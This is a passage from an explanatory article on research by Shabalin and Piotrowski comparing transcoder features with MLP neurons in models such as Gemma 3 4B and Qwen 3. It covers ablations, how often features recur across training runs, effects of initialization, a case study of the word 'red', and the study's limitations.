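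Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the 24 are artefacts of incomplete training. But if the 24 contributed nothing, removing them along with the 63 should have left accuracy at about 75%, not 31%. The two groups may partly compensate for each other, so that the model can do without the 24 only while the 63 are present. Or removing the 63 may already leave the model's lead for the right answer so small that a little more damage lowers accuracy a lot. Measuring that lead, instead of the share of right answers, would help to separate these explanations. The experiment does show that close copies of the neurons matter for addition, but removing them alone accounts for less than a third of the total drop in accuracy.

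### Features that come back, and features that barely move

If a feature reflects something in the model, a second transcoder trained from a different random start should learn it too. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a feature as recurring if the second transcoder had a feature whose encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the original's. In their transcoder with 256,000 features and 64 active at a time, 89% of neuron features recurred, compared with about 3% of the rest.

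Neuron features therefore made up 78% of the recurring features in a dictionary of 32,000 features, 62% in one of 256,000 and 48% in one of a million. Going from 256,000 features to a million added only about 1,600 recurring features, so another training run wouldn't find most of the added features.

JumpReLU transcoders gave different results. With 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred from one run to the next and only 13,000 were neuron features, so more than 50,000 recurred without matching any single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't know what these features are. The public Gemma transcoders in which neuron features were so active also use JumpReLU, so the claim that most reliable features are neurons may not hold for them.

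Random initialization may explain why so many features in the other transcoders don't recur. After 15,000 training steps, the encoders of neuron features were typically almost perpendicular to their starting directions. For the other features, the median cosine with the starting direction was 0.48, and many were still above 0.8. A large part of such an encoder is left over from its random initialization, which differs between runs.

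Some of this contrast follows from the definition. A random starting direction is nearly perpendicular to every neuron, so an encoder whose cosine with a neuron is 0.7 can't have a cosine much above 0.71 with its starting direction. But neuron features moved much further than this requires. They are also active more often, which gives training more chances to adjust them, though that didn't explain the whole difference. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most active features moved far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron.

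Shabalin and Piotrowski then initialized each encoder to a randomly chosen neuron's effective encoder, plus a little noise, and trained the transcoder as before. The share of features whose encoder had a cosine above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%. Nearly all the encoders were above that threshold before training began, so the 92% mostly means that training left them near where they started. The transcoder reached the same loss as before, but faster, so the training objective hardly distinguishes between a dictionary in which a tenth of the encoders align with neurons and one in which nearly all of them do.

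The change was smaller on both sides at once. In one comparison, the share of features with cosines above 0.6 on both the encoder and the decoder rose from about 8% to about 30%. (The paper also reports that decoder alignment rose from 12% to 93% at a threshold of 0.5, which is hard to square with that comparison.)

In an ordinary, randomly initialized transcoder, a neuron feature is still a real finding. Chance can't explain a cosine of 0.7 in 2,560 dimensions, so training must have moved the feature there. The number of neuron features is harder to interpret. A low count may only mean that many encoders stayed close to their random initialization. If the transcoder was initialized from neurons, a high count isn't evidence that the model's features are neurons.

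Training can miss many matches even under ideal conditions. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a new MLP to copy layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. The new MLP had the same design and number of neurons, so an exact copy was possible, but only 72.6% of the original neurons had a match at 0.7 on both sides. The figure fell to 28.2% when the copy had half as many neurons and to 6.3% when it had a quarter as many. The neurons with the strongest activations were the most likely to have a match.

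Some of the neurons without a match were still represented in the copy, which a search for single matching weights would have missed. One original neuron responds to opening brackets before asides. In the copy with a quarter as many neurons, its best weight match had a cosine of 0.256. But a neuron that responds to dashes, along with others for commas, new lines and digits, pushed the output in the right direction on the same tokens. The original bracket neuron was among the 32 most active in its layer on 87 of the 100 tokens where the dash neuron was most active.

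### What learned features add

If a transcoder mostly copied neurons, one could use the neurons instead. Shabalin and Piotrowski tried this by keeping only the most active neurons in each layer and training a linear map to correct the layer's output. The model's predictions were closer to the original's with this method than with transcoders, although the MLP's output was reconstructed less accurately. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the linear map was trained partly to match the original model's predictions and the transcoders were not. Without the linear map, the neurons did much worse.

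In all eight models tested, the best single neuron also recognised broad concepts better than the best single transcoder feature, by an average of 0.01 to 0.07 AUC across 113 text classification tasks. But Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that a neuron can do well on such a task by responding to something correlated with the concept.

In their own test, for example, they took 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", and looked for units that distinguish each pair from its words used separately. Neurons reached an average AUC as high as 0.988. However, the text that most activated each chosen unit contained the pair for 75.6% of the features of a public Gemma 3 4B transcoder and for none of the neurons. The neurons were useful for telling the test sentences apart, but they responded mainly to something else.

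This advantage again depends on the training method. For Qwen 3 4B, the top example contained the right pair 21.7% of the time for one type of transcoder, but only 2.6% for a plainer type with a similar AUC, and 0.6% for the neurons. Learned features can therefore represent specific phrases that no single neuron does, but not every transcoder learns such features.

Learned features are also more interpretable than neurons beyond the strongest activations, as described earlier. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this by giving a language model ten excerpts for each of two units and asking it which unit an eleventh excerpt belonged to. Ye and colleagues' results fit this, since neurons scored better in their tests when only the ten most active neurons on each token counted.

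A case study of the word "red" suggests how a transcoder can improve on neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski prompted Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red" and examined layer 22. Three neurons were active, none of them specific to the colour. The first responds to "red" but also to "transparent", the second to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding pieces of words such as "ted". In one of their transcoders, the strongest examples for two features were all of "red", and the encoders of those features align only weakly with the first neuron.

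The decoder of one of these features is close to a mixture of neurons' output weights. Its cosine is 0.73 with the first neuron alone and 0.85 with the best combination of four. If the other neurons' directions were random and evenly spread, adding the best three would raise the cosine only to about 0.74. Most of the feature's direction seems to come from the "red" and "transparent" neuron, with corrections from neurons for colour and for the sound of the word. Comparing only decoders at a threshold of 0.7 would count the feature as a copy of the first neuron and miss the difference in tuning.

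Shabalin and Piotrowski treat this as weak evidence because it concerns one prompt and one transcoder. In the public transcoder for the same layer, the feature that matches the first neuron mixes "red" with "transparent", as the neuron does. They are also unsure whether the model uses the cleaner features. A transcoder could separate "red" from "transparent" because that helps it reconstruct the output, even if no later layer treats the two differently.

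They also studied only base models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, mostly on English text, and ran their most detailed experiments on one layer of one model. They measured interpretability automatically, with no systematic human evaluation. They focused on strong activations, although they suspect that weak activations and patterns spread over several tokens can be just as interpretable.

Most of the evidence also comes from dense models, in which every neuron in a layer is available on every token. Many of the strongest open models use a mixture of experts, which splits each MLP into many small ones and uses only a few on each token. A layer in such a model can have more than 130,000 neurons, about half as many as a typical transcoder has features. In a transcoder for one layer of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, 15.8% of features were neuron features, but they covered only 25.6% of the layer's neurons.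 Neurons in these models may also be more specific. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, neurons in the experts had the right word pair in their top example 20.1% of the time, close to the rate for the better of the two Qwen transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders with fewer than four times as many features as the MLP has neurons, which in practice rules out transcoders for mixture-of-experts models.
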